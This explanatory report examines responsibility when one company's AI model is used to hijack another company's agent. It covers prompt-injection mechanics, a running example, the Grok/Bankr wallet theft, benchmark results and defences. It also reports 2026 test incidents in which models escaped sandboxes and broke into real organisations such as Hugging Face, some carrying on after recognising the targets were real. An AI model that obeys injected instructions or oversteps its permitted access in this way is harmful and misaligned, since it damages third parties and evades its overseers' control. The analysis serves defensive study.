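# Responsibility when one AI company's model is used to attack another company's

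## What does it mean for one company's model to be used against another's?

Cross-vendor harm occurs when one company's artificial intelligence (AI) model helps to compromise an AI agent that runs on another company's model. For example, an attacker might use one company's image generator to make a picture containing instructions, then place it where another company's AI assistant, with access to email or a bank account, will see it. If the assistant follows the instructions, its actions cause the damage, but only the image generator's company could have noticed the request for the picture. It is then harder to settle who should have prevented the loss, who pays for it and who has to warn whom, because the facts are spread across several firms, some of which have no dealings with one another.

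### Generators, agents and prompt injection

A generator is a model that produces images, text or code on request. Someone types a description, the model returns a file, and nothing further happens until a person uses it.

An agent is an AI system that reads material and then acts through tools such as email, payments or a browser, though definitions vary in the detail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent products as they stood at the end of 2025, and applied four tests instead of proposing its own definition. A system had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things in the world outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, this meant write access to a computer and at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance. Six of the 30 products could start work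 in response to an event such as a new email and carry out the task with no human involved. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists starting transactions and making payments among the things that agents do directly.

The two words describe a model's job more than the model itself. The same model may write text for a customer in one product and drive an agent in another.

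In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, to make the agent serve someone other than its user. *Understanding prompt injections* (OpenAI, 2025) compares this to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away sensitive information. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to deal with the emails that came in overnight. One is from an attacker, and the agent ends up sending that attacker the user's bank statements.

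The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, most people pictured the attacker as the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) showed that an attacker with no direct access could also inject instructions by leaving them in material the system was likely to retrieve, which is now called indirect prompt injection. They argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions".

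The line blurs because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens, the small units in which it processes text, and computes a likely next token from the whole sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers used to take over databases by typing commands into ordinary fields on a web page. Engineers fixed this by passing the contents of the field in a form that the database engine can never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. Developers can mark the untrusted parts of the input and train a model to give them less authority, and both measures help somewhat. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models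 tend to infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, not from its label.

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. They can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he doubts that anyone can repair them completely. He concludes that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. It might make an assistant that can pay invoices pay the wrong person, whereas an assistant that can only summarise documents would produce a bad summary.

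These attacks can also come through images, which many current models take in along with text. The UK government warns in *AI Insights* (2026) of attackers who embed instructions in images attached to emails.

### A running example

Suppose an unknown attacker uses an image generator from Company A (the generator company) to make an image containing a prompt injection. The attacker sends the image to Business D (the operator), which uses an AI agent to handle its incoming correspondence. Company C (the product company) built the agent on a model from Company B (the model company) and chose the agent's tools and permissions. The agent reads the image and follows the injected instructions, and D loses $100,000.

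B and C are often separate companies. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Firms that sell agents build them on another company's model, except for the leading AI companies and some Chinese developers. B and C can also be the same company, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. D then deals with a single supplier, which holds the records of both the model and the product.

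| Party | What it can see | What it can control | Its contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (generator company) | The request, the finished image and the account behind it | Whether to make the image, and whether to keep serving the account | With the attacker, through its terms of use |
| Company B (model company) | What the agent sends to the model and what the model returns, if B keeps records | The model's training and the filters around it | With C |
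| Company C (product company) | The agent's inputs and actions, if C logs them | The agent's tools, its default permissions and the points where it must ask for approval | With B and D |
| Business D (operator) | The incoming image, whatever activity the product displays, and the missing money | Which tasks and accounts to hand to the agent | With C |

Only Company A sees the request, but it does not see the harm, which B, C and D can see between them. A and D also have no contract, so neither has promised the other anything.

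How much A learns from the request is debatable. OpenAI reports that its automated monitors can catch people who develop and test injections on its platform before they use them elsewhere, so a company in A's position can detect some attacks. However, OpenAI gives no figures, and its remark covers the whole platform without mentioning images specifically. A also cannot tell from the image which agent will read it or how much that agent may spend, and the customer might be a security tester working with the target's permission. If A has released its model for anyone to run on their own computer, it does not see the requests they make there.

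Companies on the other side also have incomplete information. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer of a model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The firm that adapts the model for a particular use is often smaller and less technically capable. The business at the end of the chain understands its own use best, but may never hear of weaknesses that others found earlier, sometimes because they were kept commercially confidential. Neumann and Singh (2026) make a similar point in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, writing that each company typically sees and controls only the part it manages, and that usually nobody can observe all the parts together.

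Both papers argue from the structure of the industry and do not measure how much each firm knows. The agent index gives a little evidence on this. Ten of its 30 products gave detailed traces of what the agent had done, while 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the customer hit a limit. Staufer and colleagues worked mainly from public documents, so some products may keep better records than those documents show. Still, it is quite possible for D to know that the money has gone but have nothing that connects the payment to an image.

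Company A is outside this supply chain, and its image came in from outside like any other attachment. B supplies C and C supplies D, so warnings about known weaknesses can in principle follow the same route as the contracts. A rule requiring suppliers to tell their customers more would therefore improve matters among B, C and D, but it would not change A's position.

### Three senses of responsibility

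Calling a company responsible for D's loss may mean that it helped cause the loss, that it deserves blame, or that the law can make it pay. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these senses using categories from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility has the weakest requirements: an actor's contribution must have been a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. The attacker meets this test, and so do A, B, C and D, because the loss required an image, a model, an agent and permission to pay. For moral responsibility, the actor must also have been able to act otherwise and to foresee the consequences, and it deserves blame only if it fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. Legal responsibility depends on the jurisdiction. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires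 that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. A contract claim is narrower still, since contractual duties run between the parties to the contract, with very limited exceptions, so D could bring one against C but not against A.

The AI systems can cause the loss but can't be responsible for it. Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system treats them as persons, and hold that they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act differently. Any blame or liability therefore has to fall on people and institutions. Porter and colleagues warn that it tends to fall on whoever is closest to the accident, since that party is the easiest to sue, even when more distant firms contributed more. In the running example, D's own staff are the closest.

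Reed and colleagues discuss an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that accountability is coherent only where one party has both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. In the example, only the attacker, who is unknown, had both. A could have declined to make the image but knew little about its use. D could have withheld the power to make payments but knew little about the model's weaknesses. The companies may still owe something, but anyone who argues that one of them is responsible has to say what that company could have known and what it could have done about it at the time.

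### Four forms of the problem

In the running example, the image that A's model generated contains the injection and causes the harm, so the causal link between A and the loss is short. An investigator who has the image might be able to work out where it came from.

An attacker can also use a model to help write an injection, working on the text with a chatbot or coding assistant, revising it, and then planting it without further help. Company A may learn more from this than from a request for a picture, because a long conversation can reveal the attacker's purpose and OpenAI aims its monitors at this sort of activity. The evidence may be weaker afterwards, though, because the attacker may have rewritten so much that nothing in the final text points to A.

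Sometimes the tool used in an attack is another agent. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) describes work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on coding agents from different vendors that run on the same computer. An injection takes over one agent, which then loosens the restrictions on the other. By then, well-designed agents could no longer loosen their own restrictions, but that safeguard did not cover what one agent might do to another. Unlike Company A, the vendor of the hijacked agent received no suspicious request, and its own product was the first to fail. It also normally has a contract with the victim, since someone who runs both agents will usually have accepted both vendors' terms, whereas A has no contract with D.

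In each of these cases, an outsider misuses the model. A model can also attack a real business while the AI company that made it is testing it. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini did this to three companies in May 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were involved in similar incidents. These are not strictly cross-vendor harms, because the business under attack need not have an agent of its own, but they raise a related question, because a company is again harmed by a model it never agreed to deal with. Here, though, the AI company is the operator. It chose to run the test, either itself or through an outside evaluator, and it can arrange to see both the task the model received and what the model did.

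## What has happened in public so far?

As of early December 2026, no named company's image generator is publicly known to have made an image that hijacked another named company's agent. The closest case was in May 2026, when text from one company's chatbot led another company's agent to give away about $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

Some of the other public cases are real attacks, in which someone planted prompt injections for agents in actual use to find. Others are demonstrations staged by researchers, which hurt nobody. The best-documented cases are accidents during testing, in which models broke into real businesses while their developers or outside evaluators were measuring the models' hacking skills.

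The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. To establish one, an investigator would have to trace an image to the model that generated it and link it to something an agent did, and different companies hold the evidence for each. A business that has lost money also has little reason to find out which model made the image.

### Content from another company's model

The May 2026 case was a real attack. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people publicly on the social network X. Bankr, a separate company, runs a bot that makes cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted there, and it had automatically set up a wallet for Grok's account. An attacker posted a message that led Grok to write a reply that Bankr's bot processed as an instruction, and the bot transferred tokens out of the wallet.

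In BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account alone controlled it. About 80% of the funds have since been returned, and the rest is in dispute.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relies partly on what other people posted at the time, because the attacker's message had disappeared before CryptoSlate could review it. The size of the loss is uncertain. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000, and the press reports collected in the AI Incident Database differ by the same amount.

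In the running example's terms, xAI was in Company A's position and Bankr in Company C's. The case fully fits the definition of cross-vendor harm only if Bankr's bot ran on a model other than xAI's. But Grok wrote its reply in public, so nobody had to work out which model had produced the text. The reply was also harmless until it reached a bot that treated it as a command. To stop it, xAI would have needed to know how Bankr's bot behaved, while Bankr had designed the bot to act on public posts. There was also no obvious Business D, because the money sat in a wallet attached to Grok's own account.

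In December 2025, Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection while no headline-grabbing case had caused real economic harm. The Bankr theft came five months later. It was small for a financial crime, and most of the money came back, but it shows that one company's model can produce text that makes another company's agent send money.

In 2025, a team at the University of Oxford showed in an experiment that pictures which look normal to a person can misdirect an agent that works by looking at the screen, for example by making it open a website of the attacker's choice. When Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* appeared that year, there were no known cases of such attacks outside experiments.

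The Oxford team needed access to the model inside the agent, so it used open-source models, which anyone can inspect and run. An attacker who did the same on a private computer would send no request to an image generator, so no Company A would have a chance to refuse. The demonstration shows that images can hijack agents, but it does not show that attackers need a commercial generator to make such images.

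### Injections of unknown authorship

Criminals have planted prompt injections in web pages and emails. They could have used a chatbot to help write any of these, but nobody has publicly shown that they did. A person can write a few sentences of instructions unaided, so without records from the model's maker, it is hard to tell from the text whether a chatbot was involved.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes two such campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the web. One used a page posing as software documentation to try to persuade coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a worthless licence key. The page also tried to cheat human developers. The other used a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, to try to make agents treat the fake site as the real one.

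The successes Zscaler reported came from its own tests, not from victims. It sent an agent to the sites using 26 models in turn. Four of them made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Without a trusted reference for the real DeBank site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the imitation as legitimate. No model did so when it could compare the imitation with the real site. These results make it plausible that some agents outside the tests paid, but they don't show how many, if any, visited the pages.

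Attackers have also targeted AI assistants that summarise email. In October, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign in which each message contained an attachment that led the human recipient to stolen credentials or malicious software, and instructions for the AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, and it did not report a confirmed success.

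Barracuda's other real-world examples are closer to Business D's situation. One was an invoice email designed to make the assistant tell an employee to change a supplier's payment details, so that the company would pay the attacker. A person still makes the payment, and the assistant only has to mislead them. Another was a CV written to get its author a perfect score from an AI screening tool.

Criminals also appear to be developing tools for this kind of attack, as *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August. This is evidence of intent, but it gives little indication of how often the attacks work or whether they involve a commercial model.

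### One agent helping another

The clearest example of one vendor's agent weakening another's is still Johann Rehberger's research demonstration of September 2025. In it, a hijacked coding agent loosened a second agent's restrictions, and the second could then do the same for the first. Willison gives GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code as an example of such a pair. Rehberger considered the attack entirely possible with the tools and default settings of the time, but he did not report that it had caused anyone a loss.

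A milder case happened by accident in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing whether models could break into a simulated network. UK AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet that were directed at real people and organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

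OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a post on 4 August that, in one of its two incidents, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left where anyone could find it. The other agent was presumably Mythos 5, given UK AISI's count. This was not cross-vendor harm, because neither agent attacked the other and there was no injection. Still, one company's model gained access to an account because another company's model had left the token exposed, and neither company was running the test.

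UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The most serious test accident hit Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and was running the models in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI (2026) explained in a post on 21 July that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers and broke in to get them.

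Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the incident independently and counted about 700 agents that had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

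Hugging Face noticed the break-in on its own, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. It disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data.

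At that point Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and could reconstruct the attack step by step, but they could not tell whether the agent used a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A business like D, with one suspicious image and much less expertise, would usually find it harder to identify Company A, unless the file carried some mark of its origin.

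OpenAI linked its models to the break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to discover agents attacking its internal systems in a separate incident. While investigating that alert on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. The same day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's own models were probably responsible. It announced this publicly on 21 July, a week after the break-in ended.

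In its first post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That is fair as a description of the alert on 19 July, but the August report shows that the victim had found the break-in first. It also shows that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop it:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same series of tests. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them.
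- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software they later escaped through. OpenAI took it offline, reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog, and tightened the settings. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet by another route the next day.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. As the operator, it could see far more than Company A. But a company can have all the relevant records and not know what its models are doing, because someone has to read and understand the records.

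On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the attack. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI had found a few more such accounts from other tests, and said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

One of the services was Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that Hugging Face had to amend its account to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. The agents had got into an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers, which was also a victim, and had used it without the customer's knowledge as a base for the main attack.

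During the clean-up, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which Forlini identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack material. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. It said that this was not an argument against safeguards, and that it was passing the feedback on to the providers. But the episode complicates the idea that more refusals make everyone safer. The attacking models were running without their usual filters, so in this case the refusals hindered only the victim.

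### Anthropic, Meta and their shared testing firm

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, one of them in four runs. The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

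The worst breach happened because Irregular's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, it found the real company instead, took credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In another test, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the software. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic counts the company among the three organisations breached, but does not say who owned the other 14 systems. In the last test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

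Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its makers intend. Its main reason is that the models mostly believed they were in an exercise. This fits the internal research model reasonably well, since it stopped once it concluded that its target was real. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four runs that model recognised that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

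Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, months before the review began. When Anthropic published its account, the two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third.

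On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had also exploited a real website during a test, again because of a coincidence of names. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Earlier that day, The Information had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the hacked company's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters (Pardesi, Sultan and Dey) that the Meta case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. Meta gave much less detail than OpenAI or Anthropic, but told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

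Adding up the companies' figures could overstate the number of victims. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to a single test scenario, in which models from several of its customers attacked the same real domain. One business may therefore account for part of Anthropic's total and also appear in another company's disclosure. Irregular found such behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It attributed the late discovery to this rarity and to the difficulty of spotting a real attack in logs full of simulated ones.

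| Whose model | Who noticed first | When the victim was told | First public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face | 20 July, by OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Anthropic (three organisations) | Anthropic, 23–24 July | From 27 July, by Anthropic | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI (website in Irregular's test) | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | No date given | 4 August, by OpenAI |
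| Meta (one company in Irregular's test) | Not stated | No date given | 5 August, after a press report |

Irregular said it had made sure the affected parties were notified, but gave no dates. It waited to publish its own account until all the customers involved had commented publicly, out of respect for their disclosure processes. The public therefore learned about the fault at Irregular in stages, largely on its customers' schedule.

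Hugging Face's detection and disclosure gave OpenAI something to compare its own evidence with. OpenAI's announcement then led to Anthropic's review, which alerted Irregular. If Hugging Face, the first victim, had been less capable or kept quiet, the later cases might have taken much longer to come out.

Anthropic and Meta did not name the organisations their models had broken into, so most of what victims have said publicly comes from Hugging Face. In a statement that OpenAI published with its first post, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets vetted defenders use its models for security work. Delangue was more worried in a later interview with CBS, where he said he feared the spread of attacks by agents whose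 creators are not accountable for them. But he has no plans to sue OpenAI, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, so a court looks unlikely to decide who is responsible for this break-in.

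## How well can the makers of the attacked agent protect it?

Companies B and C can stop most prompt injections in tests, but not yet all of them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that no attack got past the full safeguards on its Claude Fable 5.1 model when it worked in a browser. When the same model wrote code, an automated attacker got past the safeguards on about one attempt in eight. If B or C could easily have stopped the injection, Company A has less responsibility, because there is less reason to expect it to have refused to make the image.

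### Tests with injections on screen

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on injections displayed on their screens. The team, mostly at the National University of Singapore, built working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, and wrote 306 test cases for them. In each case, a user gives the agent a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, and leaves it to work alone until it comes across the attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or how the agent works, and controls only what an ordinary seller or message sender could.

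Some of the agents were computer-use agents, which can open files and run commands on the user's machine. The others were browser agents, which act only on web pages. The attacker wanted them to leak private information, do something unauthorised such as altering a file, or both. The researchers recorded attempts at the attacker's task separately from completions, and counted only completions as successes. Three language models judged each run by majority vote.

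Attacks succeeded in 51% of cases against computer-use agents and 100% against browser agents on the platforms where they worked best, but the averages were lower. Adding warnings to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, made little difference. Extra training and the vendors' own defences helped somewhat. The agents often failed to recognise attacks, especially in email, and an image might well reach Business D that way. A person would usually have spotted these injections, so the results apply mainly to agents that nobody is watching.

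*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Berkeley and Meta, reports that the attacks in VPI-Bench no longer work reliably on leading models. In the study's own tests, however, attacks elicited harmful tool calls at least 47% of the time from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What the companies publish

AI companies usually report their own tests in a system card, a document released with a new model. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published on prompt injection by about June 2026 and found that no two had measured the same thing.

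| Company | What it tested | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8) | A browser agent in 129 web environments | Professional testers' attacks, ten attempts per environment | 31.5% of attempts succeeded before safeguards, 0.5% after |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Connectors, which link the model to other services | Attacks OpenAI already knew about | A robustness score of 0.963, where 1 is best |
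| Google (Gemini 3) | No published test | None published | A claim of greater resistance, without a figure |
| Meta (Llama) | Separate protective software, on 97 tasks | A public benchmark | 17.6% succeeded without the software, 1.75% with it |

OpenAI's score looks much better than Anthropic's first figure, since it seems to mean that fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded. But a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones, and a connector gives it different material than a web page does. Meta's figures measure how much its protective software helps on a public benchmark, so they give little idea of how a finished product would perform. There was no comparable figure for Google.

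Even one company's figures vary a great deal between uses. When Opus 4.8 worked on code, 7.03% of single attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The model's browser agent was much more vulnerable than its coding agent without safeguards, but less vulnerable with them. A buyer who saw only one of the four success rates could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Newer models have mostly resisted attacks better. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but it also describes the model as more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

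OpenAI now reports results for direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, separately from those for indirect injection, the kind in the running example. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for the next model as 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for Business D, and it means that nearly 3% of those attacks worked.

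The closest thing to a fair comparison is a shared benchmark that the security company Gray Swan developed with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. The version in Anthropic's September card contains 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios and estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. That chance was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

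Anthropic's lead is large, but the models were not tested under identical conditions. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with Anthropic's standard filters but without its special defences against injection. It ran the other models through their public services, and Anthropic did not know what safeguards those included. Scores from different editions of the benchmark also can't safely be compared, even for the same model. Opus 5 scored 2.0% when it came out in July and 4.8% in September, but by September Anthropic's report covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the test set-up had changed.

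### How much depends on the attacker

Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker, which improves its injections by trial and error. For Anthropic's September card, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. A stronger version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded on 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios. When Anthropic switched on the software that screens incoming material for injections, the rates fell to 0.39% and 18.21%.

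Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's advantage unrealistic, because it had practised on the scenarios in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and they risk discovery if they keep trying. That is a good reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast. But the weaker attacker had practised on the same scenarios, so the practice doesn't explain the gap between the two results. Opus 5's rate in the first test was low partly because the attacker wasn't very good.

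A low success rate per attempt can also give false comfort, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand businesses for very little money. Although only 0.39% of attempts succeeded, the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios, or 28%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 1 − (1 − 0.0039)²⁰⁰, or about 54%, of scenarios. The lower observed figure suggests that a few scenarios were much weaker than the rest.

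The September card also describes how filters against one kind of misuse made the agent easier to hijack. Anthropic's filters detect requests that might help someone with hacking and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, they passed on about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. On the shared benchmark the switch made no measurable difference, so the problem may be limited to certain kinds of work. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

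### The same model in two products

In July 2026, researchers at the University of Missouri–Kansas City published GhostCommit, a demonstration that used an image to make coding agents leak credentials. Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026) reports that the researchers ran each combination of product and model ten times. Anysphere's coding product Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked the credentials in every run with Claude Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, refused every time with the same version of Sonnet.

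Claude Code also refused with every other model the researchers tried, so something in the product's design seems to have mattered, such as which files it loads or how far it trusts instructions in them. Its success can't be explained just by Anthropic having made both the product and the model.

The product can make a big difference, since the same model leaked secrets in all ten runs in one product and refused ten times in another. But Hyrax goes too far in concluding that the product, not the model, determines the exposure. In Antigravity, Claude Opus began to follow the injected instructions, then recognised the deception and deleted its output, whereas Sonnet leaked the secrets. Hyrax also sells software that checks code for this sort of leak, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The results come from a single attack, so they are weak evidence of how the products would rank against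 other attacks.

So Company B can't vouch for every product that others build on its model, and Company C can't rely on B's published figures alone. For example, the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own browser products with all their safeguards. VentureBeat points out that companies building on the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't get those safeguards. If C were such a company and added no protection of its own, the 31.5% would be a better starting point for estimating its risk, though C's product would also differ from the one Anthropic tested.

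A sensible division of duties would make each company responsible for what it can change. B can train the model to resist injections, publish test results for each kind of use with and without safeguards, and tell C exactly which safeguards it will receive. C can test the finished product, decide which material the agent may treat as instructions, and limit what the agent can do. C cannot retrain B's model, and B may know little about C's product. So a weakness that appears in many products that use B's model suggests that B is responsible, while one that appears in C's product but not in others using the same model suggests that C is. This division does not settle what the law would require of C.

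### Training, screening, permissions and confirmation

B's main defence is training. OpenAI trains its models to give more weight to instructions from trusted sources than to those in, say, a web page. It also uses automated attackers to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play, in which a system improves through repeated contests. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the common robustness tests, so those tests were no longer very informative. Training protects every product that uses the model, but only as far as the model can generalise from the attacks it has seen.

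Either B or C can add screening. Some screens inspect incoming material before the model acts on it, and others inspect what the agent is about to do and block dangerous actions. Anthropic's auto mode combines the two, so an attack has to get past both. In Anthropic's latest browser tests, this reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero across 110 environments. Screening also helps against new attacks, because OpenAI can update its monitors quickly when it discovers one. But the coding results show that a determined attacker can still get past a screen on incoming material.

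Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do after an injection has succeeded. OpenAI advises users to give an agent only the access its task requires. Its Atlas browser, for instance, lets an agent do research while logged out of the user's accounts. OpenAI also runs some of its tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the harm they can do. C decides which of these restrictions its product offers and which are on by default, and D decides how to use them.

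OpenAI also warns against broad instructions, such as telling an agent to go through the user's emails and do whatever is necessary, because they make it easier for an injection to influence the agent. Business D has given its agent a job close to this. D could ask the agent only to sort the invoices and prepare replies, and leave payments to another system, but D would lose some of the convenience it is paying for.

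The last defence is to have a person check what the agent does. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase, and on sensitive sites such as banks it stops if the user looks at another tab. This can prevent a loss even when the model and the screens have both failed, if the person pays attention and can tell what is wrong. A request to approve a payment to a familiar supplier may look normal even though the account number belongs to the attacker.

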